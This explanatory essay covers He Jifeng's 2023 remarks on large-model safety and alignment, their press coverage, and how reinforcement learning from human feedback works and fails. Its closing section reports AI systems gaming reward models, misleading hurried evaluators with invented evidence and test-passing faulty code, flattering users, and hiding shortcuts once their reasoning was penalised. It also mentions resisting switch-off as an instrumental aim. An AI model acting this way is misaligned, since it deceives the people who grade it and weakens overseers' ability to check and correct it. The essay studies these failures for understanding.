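# He Jifeng's 2023 speech on large-model safety and value alignment

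## Who is He Jifeng, and what does he mean by trustworthy AI?

He Jifeng (何积丰, born in Shanghai in August 1943) is a Chinese computer scientist and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In July 2023 he spoke about the safety of large AI models at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. "Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for a very large neural network trained on broad data, such as the one behind ChatGPT. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules that somebody wrote.

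Two other terms recur in discussion of his speech. Value alignment (价值对齐) means making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit human values and intentions. Trustworthy AI (可信人工智能) is AI whose reliability, data handling and accountability people can check. The two overlap, but a system could keep perfect logs and leak no data while pursuing a goal nobody wants, or behave exactly as people want and still be impossible to audit. He came to both ideas late in his career, from a field concerned with proving that programs do what they should.

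### From Fudan to Oxford and back

He graduated in mathematics from Fudan University in Shanghai in 1965 and then taught for twenty years at East China Normal University, also in Shanghai. He spent 1980–81 as a visiting scholar in California, at Stanford and the University of San Francisco. From 1984 to 1998 he was a senior research fellow in the Programming Research Group at Oxford, where he worked closely with Tony Hoare, who invented the quicksort algorithm and a logic for reasoning about programs.

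Their best-known joint work is the book *Unifying Theories of Programming* (1998). Computer scientists had by then built many mathematical accounts of programming, such as one for programs that run step by step and another for processes that exchange messages, each with its own notation and idea of correctness. Hoare and He proposed a common framework in which a program is a logical statement about what an observer could see before the program starts and after it stops. A requirement is the same kind of statement. A program P is correct for a requirement S exactly when P implies S for all values of the observed quantities.

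He had been a professor at East China Normal University since 1986, and in 1998 he also took a post at the United Nations University's software institute in Macau. He moved back to Shanghai in 2005, the year the Academy elected him, and since 2019 he has also held a chair at Tongji University. *Experts call for ethically responsible AI solutions*, a report from the 2023 WAIC by the Shanghai news site SHINE, introduced him as director of the Shanghai Academy of Artificial Intelligence Industrial Technology. His academic colleagues still associated him with programming theory, and in September 2023 they marked his eightieth birthday with a two-day symposium called "Theories of Programming and Formal Methods".

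### Writing the requirement first

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a program must do and proving that it does it. A very small program is enough to show the routine. Suppose somebody wants the whole-number square root of a whole number x, where x is at least 0. Before any code exists, they write down what counts as a right answer r:

r² ≤ x and (r + 1)² > x

When x = 10, only r = 3 meets the requirement, because 3² = 9 is at most 10 and 4² = 16 exceeds it. Choosing r = 2 fails the second half because 3² = 9 does not exceed 10, and r = 4 fails the first half because 4² = 16 is more than 10. The requirement doesn't specify how a programmer should find r.

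A program can start with r = 0, add 1 to r as long as (r + 1)² is at most x, and then return r. With x = 10, r rises from 0 to 3 and stops there because 4² is more than 10. One successful run proves little, so the proof uses an invariant, a fact that holds throughout every run. Here the invariant is r² ≤ x. It holds at the start because 0 is at most x, and it holds after each step because the program adds 1 only when the square of the new value is at most x. The program stops only when (r + 1)² exceeds x, which is the other half of the requirement. It must stop eventually because r keeps growing and x does not. The answer is therefore right for every x from 0 upwards, including values that are never tested.

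Suppose instead that the programmer had typed "less than" where "at most" belongs. For x = 10 the faulty program still returns 3, so a tester who tried only that number would pass it. For x = 9 it returns 2, because 9 is not less than 9, and it fails on every other perfect square above 0 too. The attempted proof fails because (r + 1)² might equal x when the faulty loop ends, and the requirement is that it be greater than x. In Hoare and He's terms, the faulty program, unlike the first one, does not imply the requirement.

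It matters that the requirement came first, because both programs were judged against it. Without a requirement, 2 would just have been what the program returns for 9, and nobody could have called it wrong.

This approach suits control software for trains and spacecraft fairly well, because engineers can often specify what must never happen, such as two trains occupying the same stretch of track. In October 2021, He told the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊 (2021)) that a project led by East China Normal University had contributed to the automatic docking of Shenzhou spacecraft with the Tiangong-1 space station and to Shanghai's first driverless metro service. The project had won a special prize in the city's 2019 science awards. According to the magazine, more than 50 space missions had used its techniques, from Shenzhou 7 to the weather satellite Fengyun-4. He was the founding dean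 of the university's software engineering school, so he had an interest in the project getting credit.

That project's Chinese title pairs *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety from accidents and security against attack or leaks, with *kexin* (可信), "trustworthy", the adjective also used in the Chinese term for trustworthy AI. The magazine's editors put the passage under a heading about breaking open the "black box", a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are not. So this vocabulary was already being used to describe He's software work, which dealt with programs that people had written line by line.

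### Trustworthy AI before and after 2023

Trustworthy AI had meanwhile become a policy term in China. In July 2021, CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* with JD Explore Academy, a research lab at the e-commerce company JD. Its preface opens with Xi Jinping's October 2018 demand for secure, reliable and controllable AI, then names stability, explainability and fairness as the concerns that all parties share.

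There was no settled definition of trustworthy AI for the white paper to adopt, as the research group MacroPolo pointed out a month later in *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021). The white paper's five characteristics are reliability and controllability, transparency and explainability, data protection, clear division of responsibility, and diversity and inclusiveness. MacroPolo found that they largely matched foreign ones. It counted the emphasis on testing and evaluation among the most promising of the white paper's many mechanisms. CAICT had opened a "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme that April and invited companies to submit products, although the first tests were likely to be crude because the concepts were hard to define.

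He Jifeng's own statements about trustworthy AI in those years are harder to establish. The 2021 magazine interview concerns software, and a limited search found no dated statement on AI in his own words from before 2023, though he may well have made some. At WAIC in July 2023, he asked for secure and credible data, accountable system behaviour, interpretable models, and a credible network environment and legal ethics, according to a one-sentence summary in CGTN's *Developing trustworthy and responsible AI essential* (2023). The first three resemble items in the white paper. The network environment has no obvious counterpart there, and the summary is too short to show what "legal ethics" covers.

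The same search found nothing by him from 2024 or 2025, but it was cut short, so he may have spoken in those years. His next dated remarks are from 30 October 2026, when he spoke, aged 83, at an AI session of the World Laureates Forum, a gathering of prize-winning scientists. The fullest account is *何积丰院士谈AI时代人才的三种能力* (2026), published by 羊城派 (Yangchengpai), the news app of a Guangdong newspaper group. Judging by its headline, the article gives He's views on three abilities that people need in the AI era.

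Most of what he said there concerned education. AI now does complex work that only professional researchers could do before, and he asked what is left for people to learn. He argued that AI is good at carrying out tasks and producing results, but struggles to define a real research problem on its own or to spot hidden defects and risks. People still have to supply the body of knowledge, the standards of judgement and the goal. Students used to learn the basics to produce answers themselves, but now basic knowledge is, in his phrase, an "inner yardstick" for checking what AI produces. Anyone without it is easily fooled by output that reads smoothly but is wrong.

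He therefore wanted more training in debugging and in fault injection, which means deliberately planting an error in a system. The square-root program with "less than" in place of "at most" would make a reasonable classroom exercise because it looks right and passes the obvious test, but a student who knows the conditions the answer must meet will find the flaw in a minute or two. The three abilities he named were defining problems, verifying AI output and making moral judgements.

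He spoke briefly about the systems themselves, saying that developers should not chase performance alone and that AI must be explainable, verifiable and traceable. "AI should never be a black box," he said. He argued that misuse does more damage as the technology gets stronger, so technical and governance measures have to catch risks early and let people trace who is responsible when something goes wrong.

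羊城派 recorded no definitions of the three properties. In their ordinary senses, a system is explainable if people can find out why it gave a particular output, verifiable if they can check it against a stated requirement, and traceable if they can follow a result back to the data, step or person it came from. A system can have one of these properties without the others. Anyone can verify with two multiplications that 3 is the right answer for 10, without knowing anything about the program that produced it, so even a complete black box can give verifiable answers. To verify that the program is right for every x, somebody has to read its code and find the invariant. He Jifeng used "verify" for both tasks, asking people to check output and requiring systems to allow checking. The second task is far harder with a large model, because its behaviour depends on billions of adjusted numbers rather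 than a short loop whose purpose a reader could name.

He Jifeng's views on AI may reflect his background in formal methods. Defining the problem looks like writing the requirement, and verifying the output looks like checking r against it. But this link is inferred from his career. He does not present his views on AI as an extension of his work on programs in either the 2023 reports or the 2026 one, and plenty of people with no background in proof also ask for AI that humans can explain and check. East China Normal University, his old university, gave its 2025 summer school on trustworthy software the theme "Formal Verification and Trustworthy AI", according to its *2025 ECNU International Summer School on Trustworthy Software Successfully Held* (2025). This lends the inference some support, but it is evidence about the institution and only indirectly about him.

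Whitfield Diffie, the cryptographer and 2015 Turing Award winner, explicitly connected formal methods to AI safety at a Beijing conference in June 2026, which the technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) covered in *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026). Diffie argued that current approaches to AI safety, which rely on feedback control, work poorly, and that the future belongs to formal methods, in which developers write a specification, then the program, then a proof that the program meets the specification. Diffie expected AI to become the tool that carries out the proofs. That might well make proving easier, but it leaves open where the specification comes from, and nobody has yet written the equivalent of r² ≤ x for an honest or fair answer.

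He Jifeng said in both 2023 and 2026 that people should be able to understand how a model reaches its results, and that somebody should be answerable for what it does. Traceability, which he also mentioned in 2026, was among his requests in SHINE's 2023 report. The 2026 remarks add verifiability and omit data security and the network environment. These changes may mean little, because each report is a journalist's selection from a longer talk, and the 2026 article was mainly about teaching.

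The larger shift is that the 2026 article puts much of the burden on users, who have to know enough to catch the machine's mistakes. The 2023 summaries list properties that an AI system and its surroundings should have. The 2026 article also doesn't mention value alignment, a theme of the 2023 speech. Developers who work on value alignment try to build human values into the system's own behaviour, while He Jifeng's third ability, moral judgement, is something he wanted schools to train in people. The two aims are compatible, and he may hold both, but a teacher who expected value alignment to succeed completely would have less reason to insist on training people's moral judgement.

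## What did he say in Shanghai, and how was it reported?

WAIC ran from 6 to 8 July 2023, mostly at the World Expo Exhibition and Convention Center. The Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) sponsored it with several national ministries, the internet regulator and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, of which He Jifeng was a member. ChatGPT had come out seven months earlier, and more than 30 large models were on show. Xinmin Weekly noted in its conference coverage that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners had needed only about a month to quadruple the length of text their model InternLM could take in at once.

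Chen Bing, who wrote that coverage, began with two mistakes made by AI systems. A chatbot had described Lu Xun and Zhou Shuren as two different writers, although Lu Xun is Zhou's pen name. When the magazine asked an OpenAI system for experts in a certain field, it gave eight names, each with a university, but the universities had never heard of any of them. Chen wrote that academics and companies at the conference were calling for safe, reliable and controllable AI.

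A search of the Chinese and English press found only two reports of what He Jifeng said there, both very short and in English. SHINE quoted one sentence and CGTN paraphrased one. Neither outlet gave the day, session, organiser or title of his talk, and the search found no transcript. Neither connected him with value alignment or with training on human feedback. He may have discussed both in July, but the search found no evidence that he did. His only account of alignment that can be dated comes from another Shanghai conference two months later.

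### The two July reports

SHINE and CGTN gave nearly the same list of requirements for trustworthy AI in the same order, but only SHINE included traceability and only CGTN included interpretable models, so neither can have taken its whole version from the other. More likely, two journalists separately translated the same Chinese remarks, or the same press handout, and each left something out. If so, the reports are good evidence that he gave some such list, but they aren't two independent accounts of a speech.

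Both outlets used some form of the odd phrase about a "credible" network environment, which may be a translation error. The Chinese word was probably *kexin*, which is used in the Chinese term for "trustworthy AI". If so, he was asking for trustworthy data, a trustworthy system and a trustworthy network to run it on. That is easier to follow, but it is still unclear what he wanted from the network.

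Both headlines credited "experts", and both articles placed his sentence among product announcements. Just before it, CGTN cited an unnamed AI scientist at the conference, who spoke of challenges to "security, privacy and ethics". CGTN then introduced He Jifeng by name as if he were a new speaker, which suggests that the earlier remark was someone else's, even though privacy was his main worry in September.

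The one plausible candidate for his session is a WAIC forum on large models and AI-generated content. According to AntTech's *2023 Trusted AI White Paper*, CAICT, Tsinghua University and Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, released a white paper there on 7 July. Its chapters covered resistance to attack, explainability, fairness and privacy, and his remarks would have fitted these topics well. SHINE also followed his quotation with news of a joint proposal on trustworthy AI from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, Wuhan University and Ant. But AntTech named three people at the release ceremony and he was not one of them, so this is a guess.

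On 8 July, the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (文汇报) published a page about the conference that did not mention He Jifeng. It covered a forum on the opportunities and risks of general AI. The risk given the most space was electricity use, because intelligent computing might consume 500 billion kilowatt-hours a year by 2030. The page also included comments closer to value alignment from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun wanted developers to give AI systems extra objectives that work as guardrails, such as being honest, not deceiving or dominating people, and deferring to human goals. He expected designing these objectives to be a very hard engineering problem.

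### Alignment, two months later

He Jifeng spoke about alignment at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, which opened in Shanghai on 7 September 2023. Ant Group's chairman set out the company's AI plans on the main stage, as Peng Xin reported in *Ant Group pivots on self-developed LLMs*. Wenhui Daily covered the opening the next day in *AI不但改变生活，也为科学研究带来更多可能* (2023). This time He Jifeng had his own passage and a headline comparing large models to the Monkey King.

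He began by comparing the public mood to life in an early "dark forest", where people sense danger everywhere but can't see it clearly. Large models had been in public view for less than a year. He said they differ from earlier AI because they show signs of general intelligence and have spread very quickly into every part of work and daily life. An older system that recognised number plates could do damage only where somebody had installed it for that purpose, whereas the same large model may draft a contract and answer a medical question.

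Most of the dangers he named next concerned privacy. Personal information can leak both while developers train a model and while people use it. Users have to give up some privacy or go without the service. Because these models generate new text and images, leaks take more forms than before and are harder to prevent. A conventional database leaks a record as it was stored, but a model can also paraphrase the record or infer a person's identity from scattered details.

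He said, "To deal with these problems, we need alignment technology for large models." According to Wenhui Daily, he defined alignment as agreement between a system's goals and human values, so that the system serves its designers' interests and expectations without unexpected harmful consequences. He named two versions of reinforcement learning from feedback as the technical route, and added that people's training methods must also fit human values.

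So he did link privacy and alignment, presenting alignment as a remedy for privacy problems, but it addresses only some of them. Suppose a clinic pastes patients' notes into a chatbot to have them summarised. The notes have left the clinic, whatever goals the chatbot has. If the company that runs it also trains on the notes, the model might later repeat a patient's address to a stranger. Alignment could help here, because developers can train a model to refuse such requests, although the address may still be recoverable from the model. The forced choice between privacy and service comes from the company's terms, which a better-behaved model would not change. Encryption, limits on what companies may collect and the right to have data deleted would do more about the notes leaving the clinic and the forced choice. He Jifeng may have mentioned such measures, but the newspaper reported none.

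He Jifeng compared alignment to the golden headband in *Journey to the West*, the sixteenth-century novel in which the Monkey King, Sun Wukong, escorts the monk Tang Sanzang to India. Monkey is far stronger than the monk, but when the monk recites a spell, the band tightens and gives Monkey unbearable headaches. He Jifeng said that with such a spell in place, people can be sure that the technology won't be used arbitrarily.

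The headband doesn't quite fit the definition, though any Chinese reader would get the point at once. The definition is about the system's goals, while the headband makes it painful for Monkey to act on his wishes without changing them. He wouldn't need it if he wanted what the monk wanted. LeCun's guardrails fit the definition better, since they would be among the system's own objectives. The novel also shows what can go wrong with outside control. In one well-known episode, the monk recites the spell to punish Monkey for killing a young woman, not realizing, as Monkey had, that she was a demon in disguise. He Jifeng's remark about training methods allows for this kind of failure, since he admits that the people in control can be at fault.

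"Used arbitrarily" raises another problem, because it concerns what people do with a model. Zhang Bo, a fellow academician and one of the founders of AI research in China, distinguished deliberate misuse from accidents, according to the essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Zhang wanted law and public scrutiny to address misuse, and rigorous evaluation and supervision, from research through to use, to address accidents. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests prevents some misuse, so He Jifeng had reason to connect alignment with it. But someone who has a copy of the model and can retrain it may be able to undo that training.

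All of this comes from a few paragraphs in one newspaper. The forest, the call for alignment technology, the headband and the remark about training methods are in quotation marks, but the definition is not, so its exact wording may be the reporter's. A journalist fitting several eminent speakers onto a page could also easily have cut a step between privacy and alignment. One advantage of this account over the July reports is that it appeared in Chinese, for local readers. The same essay on Chinese scientists argues that statements of this kind are unlikely to be a show for foreigners, since few foreigners would see them. It also warns that some experts may take up AI safety to look farsighted, and that this is more likely when their interest is recent and thin. As far as the record shows, He Jifeng's interest in alignment was recent, though he had been working on reliable software for decades.

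### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both leaked data and a system with the wrong goal, so English readers are likely to notice the jump from privacy to alignment more than the audience in Shanghai did. Wenhui Daily's short account uses the word for the public's unease, then for the difference between large models and earlier AI, and then, joined to "privacy", for the problems that models bring. A translator would probably choose "insecurity", "safety" and "security" respectively, which would lose the repetition that connects the passage in Chinese.

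Translators differ on whether to translate *anquan* as "safety" or "security". Chen Bing's "safe, reliable and controllable" and Xi Jinping's 2018 demand for "secure, reliable and controllable" AI use the same three adjectives in Chinese. Zhang Jianwei, a robotics researcher, gave a plenary talk at WAIC whose Chinese title has *anquan* next to "ethics", and CML's *Prof. Dr. Jianwei Zhang at World AI Conference* (2023) translated the pair as "Safety and Ethics". In the Chinese phrase for data security, however, translators nearly always choose "security", as both July reports on He Jifeng did.

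A wrong guess can change what a text seems to be about. In 2021 Huang Tiejun, who later chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and six colleagues published a paper on three sources of risk from artificial general intelligence: models that nobody can interpret, algorithms and hardware that fail, and a machine consciousness that nobody can control. The essay on Chinese scientists reasonably treats it as early work on AI safety, but its English title refers to countermeasures for "Security Risks", which makes it sound like a paper about hackers.

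A third use of the word appears in CValues, a test that researchers at Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University released in July 2023 and presented as the first to measure how well Chinese-language models fit human values. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, the test's "safety" score measures how much harmful or risky content a model puts in its answers. A model could therefore score well on "safety" and still leak its users' data. ChatGPT scored highest, ahead of the Chinese models. A second score, for "responsibility", measures whether answers offer positive guidance and humane care, which the researchers called a higher requirement than safety.

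In He Jifeng's September remarks, "security" fits the dangers he described and "safety" fits the definition of alignment. Translating the term only as "security" would make him sound like a data-protection specialist. If "safety" were used throughout, he would seem to be worried about losing control of AI, a concern not attributed to him in the July or September reports.

The meaning of "alignment" (对齐) was also unsettled. On the same newspaper page, Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University hoped AI would be a friendly assistant that could, for example, work in dangerous places, but saw no need for it to "align with humans" by copying their bodies, behaviour or brains. Zhu meant that machines needn't resemble people, and did not object to giving them acceptable goals. To someone reading both articles, though, Zhu would have appeared to see no need for the alignment that another academic was calling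 for.

### What Chinese researchers were writing that summer

Chinese researchers were already working on the problem when He Jifeng took it up. Besides CValues, their work included Beaver, a set of tools for a modified form of human-feedback training meant to make models safer. A Peking University laboratory had released it, according to Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that follows AI safety. Concordia had also co-hosted a full day of talks on AI safety and alignment in Beijing on 10 June, with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Its newsletter reviewing the three months to late August did not mention He Jifeng. This is weak evidence that his speech was not prominent, since the newsletter was selective, but its editors were looking for items like a prominent WAIC speech on alignment by an academician.

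Xiong Deyi gave a different reason for caring about alignment in *大语言模型对齐* (Xiong, 2023), a survey presented in Harbin in August. The survey started from two arguments about intelligent agents in general. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a more intelligent system won't necessarily be kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals would benefit from the same intermediate steps. A machine built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its task if it were switched off. If both arguments hold, a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal could compete with people for resources or resist correction without being asked to.

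Xiong concluded that developers must build intelligence and goodness together, and judged that work on goodness, meaning value alignment, was lagging behind the rapid growth in capability. In Xiong's view, the need for alignment grows with the power of the system. He Jifeng argued from how widely people were using models and how much personal data passed through them, so his argument would hold even if models never became more capable. It is also easier to check, because leaks already happen. Xiong's argument covers dangers that privacy law could not address, but it depends on predictions about systems that did not exist in 2023.

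Both leave open whose values a system should have. Xiaoyuan Yi, Xing Xie and two colleagues addressed that question in *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023), which appeared in English in October. Yi and Xie had submitted a Chinese version to a journal on 3 July, three days before WAIC opened. They reviewed existing codes of AI ethics and proposed reassessing them using normative ethics, the study of what makes actions right or wrong. They also examined the moral leanings of leading language models using moral foundations theory, a psychological account that sorts moral judgements under headings such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Two models can both sound decent and still differ on how much loyalty should count against fairness, so "human values" is not yet specific enough for an engineer to design for. Yi and Xie wanted researchers to collaborate on a single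 ethical framework for AI.

The definition in Wenhui Daily does not address this difficulty, because it requires a system to fit human values and its designers' interests at once. The two can conflict over privacy itself. Suppose a company builds a chatbot to draw as much personal information out of its users as it can, and the chatbot does so. It serves its designers' interests and behaves as they expected, but few of its users would call it aligned with their values. He Jifeng said that alignment tests culture as well as technology, which may have been meant to raise the question of whose values count, but Wenhui Daily reported nothing further on the point.

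## How does training on human feedback work, and where does it fall short?

In September 2023, He Jifeng named two versions of reinforcement learning from feedback as the technical route to alignment. A search found no report of him discussing the method's limits then or in the July talk that SHINE and CGTN covered, so the criticisms below are not attributed to him.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a number called a reward, and changes to get more reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's opinions. Another common version uses the opinions of an AI model, often one that follows written principles. The human version came first, and researchers were already studying its weaknesses when He Jifeng spoke in the summer of 2023.

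### From comparisons to a trained model

Training on human feedback relies on most people being able to say which of two answers they prefer, even if they couldn't define a good answer.

Developers start with a model that can already answer questions somewhat, usually because they have trained it on a lot of text and then on sample answers that people wrote. They have it produce several answers to one question and ask people to compare them. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time.

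People work too slowly to judge every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes in a question and an answer and returns a single score, r. This formula connects the scores with the comparisons:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 for A gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives the raters' actual choices the highest probability possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 5 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

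In the last stage the original model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm tries to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is 0 if the trained model gives each answer exactly as often as the starting model did, and it grows as the two models' probabilities become more different. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this difference. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained only on judgments of the kind of answer that the starting model writes, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable.

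Training on human feedback made models much more pleasant to use. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

### A worked example

Suppose a parent asks whether a ten-year-old can walk to school alone. Answer A says yes, with some precautions, and answer B advises waiting a year. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer A. The best-fitting reward model therefore gives A a 0.6 probability of being preferred to B, so A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

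Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and β is 0.1. The objective's known best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This makes A e^(0.405/0.1) times as likely as B. That equals (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, so the trained model gives A about 98% of the time.

Setting B's score at 0 and A's at 0.405 shows why the objective favours this result over a model that simply mirrors the raters.

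| How often the model gives A | Expected reward | Penalty (β × KL) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (starting model) | 0.203 | 0 | 0.203 |
| 60% (mirrors the raters) | 0.243 | 0.002 | 0.241 |
| 98.3% (best solution) | 0.399 | 0.061 | 0.338 |
| 100% | 0.405 | 0.069 | 0.336 |

With β = 1, the best solution would have been exactly 60%. With β = 0.1, even a 51–49 vote becomes about 60–40. Developers choose β mainly to keep training stable, but it also determines how much the model reflects a minority's opinion.

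Whether 98% is a fault depends on why 40 people chose B. If the question had been what 7 times 8 is, and 40 raters had been careless, anyone would want the right answer 98% of the time. But on the parent's question, parents who disagree may all have judged correctly, because some children live beside a main road and others on a quiet lane. The formula treats both cases the same way, since it gives each answer one true score and counts disagreement as noise around it.

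### Disagreement between raters

Krasheninnikov's abstract for a July 2023 talk in Antwerp, *Reinforcement learning from human feedback and AI safety*, listed some of the method's problems, including flawed feedback and an incentive for models to manipulate the people who grade them. At the end of that month, Stephen Casper and many co-authors, including Krasheninnikov, published *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The paper called a problem fundamental if solving it would take a method that was no longer human-feedback training. These problems included diverse preferences, tasks too hard for people to judge, and the exploitation of imperfect rewards.

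The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #18* also treated differing preferences as a fundamental limit. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 leading models. The people varied significantly more than the models did. The worked example would lead us to expect this pattern, but human feedback can't explain all of it, since the models had also learned from much the same text.

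Hiring a more varied group of raters was not enough, because the answers they compared were too alike. A rater who would have preferred a more traditional reply could not choose one if none was offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found a simple remedy. They prompted the model for a set of answers that deliberately expressed different values, and training methods then learned people's varied preferences much better. The team used this approach to collect almost 200,000 comparisons, which they released publicly.

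Better data doesn't settle what to do when people split 60–40 between two answers. Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but give little information about how much it matters to them. If 60 people like A slightly more and 40 would find it useless, B may be the better answer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, training on such comparisons can leave users' average satisfaction far below what was achievable. A rival method, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, has a much better worst-case guarantee. In the 60–40 example, though, it would still choose A every time, because A wins the vote.

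Personalisation looks more promising there. A model could ask about the route, or let users set their own preferences, and then give B to the family on the main road. This works well for questions whose answers affect only the person asking, but much less well for questions about other people. A model that learns each user's opinions may also repeat them back.

### Errors that raters miss

Raters can also agree with one another and still be wrong. A contractor with a few minutes to judge a long program will probably try a couple of inputs and read the explanation. The faulty square-root program described earlier correctly returns 3 for 10, so it could easily get a good mark.

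In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested human-feedback training on questions about long passages and on programming problems, using tasks for which they had the right answers. Human evaluators had between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After the training, evaluators approved more answers, but the models had not become better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

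Nobody had asked the models to mislead. On the reading questions, the trained model became better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented or selective evidence. The model trained on programming wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try but failed more thorough ones. This is close to the incentive Krasheninnikov had described. If a persuasive wrong answer earns the same reward as a right one and is easier to produce, training will make it more common, even if the model has no intention to mislead.

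The evaluators' time limit represents a more general situation, in which the person grading the work can't check it. A developer could pay for more time, which would help with these tasks, but extra hours won't enable most raters to assess a new proof or a large piece of software.

Help from another model looks more promising. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code. Contractors planted bugs in programs and described them as if they had just found them, much like the fault injection He Jifeng recommended for students in 2026. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a criticism had found the planted bug. For programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than the reviewers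 did, though it reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

The critic also learned from human feedback, so it could in principle pick up the same habit of sounding convincing. Planted bugs reduce that danger because people can check the critic's output against a known error. But it is easier to plant an error in a program than in advice to a parent, where people may not agree that anything is wrong.

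### Flaws in the reward

A reward model can score answers wrongly even when its raters judged correctly, because it has to generalise from a limited set of comparisons. If the better answers in that set were also longer, it may learn to reward length. Training then pushes the model being trained towards longer answers as strongly as towards better ones. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it was supposed to measure does not.

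Anirudh Bharadwaj, Chaitanya Malaviya and colleagues looked for such mistakes in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They used pairs of answers in which one was rewritten to exaggerate a single feature (length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness). Reward models and similar systems favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and their choices conflicted with human preferences about 40% of the time. In the training data, the human raters' choices had a slight negative correlation with these features (−0.12 on average), while a strong reward model's choices had a positive one (0.36).

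The researchers then gave the models extra training on pairs made to counteract each bias. The share of choices that went against people's preferences fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average excess in how often the models favoured the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5% to 10.0%. Scores on a standard test of reward models did not drop. This helped, but many choices still went against people's preferences, and the training covered only five features that the researchers had thought of beforehand. A model in training may find others.

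OpenAI ran into the problem with ChatGPT. The Center for AI Safety explained in 2023 that pressing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each ChatGPT answer supplies data for human-feedback training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on those buttons, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Small-scale trials with users had gone well, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

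Raising β limits this kind of exploitation because it keeps the model closer to where it started. It also limits how much training can improve the model, and it doesn't fix faults the starting model already had.

A more thorough remedy is to drop the reward model wherever a program can check the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1. For mathematics and programming, it used simple rules to compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. The company wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it avoided a neural reward model for these tasks because of reward hacking. It still needed one for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no rule could measure. The final stage of training had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

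Checkable rewards therefore reduce the range of tasks that human opinion has to judge, and they are much closer to the formal methods that He Jifeng came from. But they leave out most of what people mean by values. They also have loopholes, since a program can pass a set of tests without doing what the tests were written to check.

Even with a correct reward, a model can learn an aim that earns high rewards in training but differs from the intended one. Krasheninnikov also listed this problem, which is called goal misgeneralisation. For example, if every rater knew the right answers, "tell the truth" and "tell people what they already believe" would earn identical rewards. The two aims would lead to different answers only later, when a user was mistaken.

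Many models write out their reasoning before answering, so one response to these problems is to check that reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google's account of a recent training run, describes how this can go wrong, in a case that did not involve human feedback. Google had a training penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, which might have looked like success, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had made the reasoning a worse guide to the model's behaviour, much as hurried evaluators' approval had become a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.
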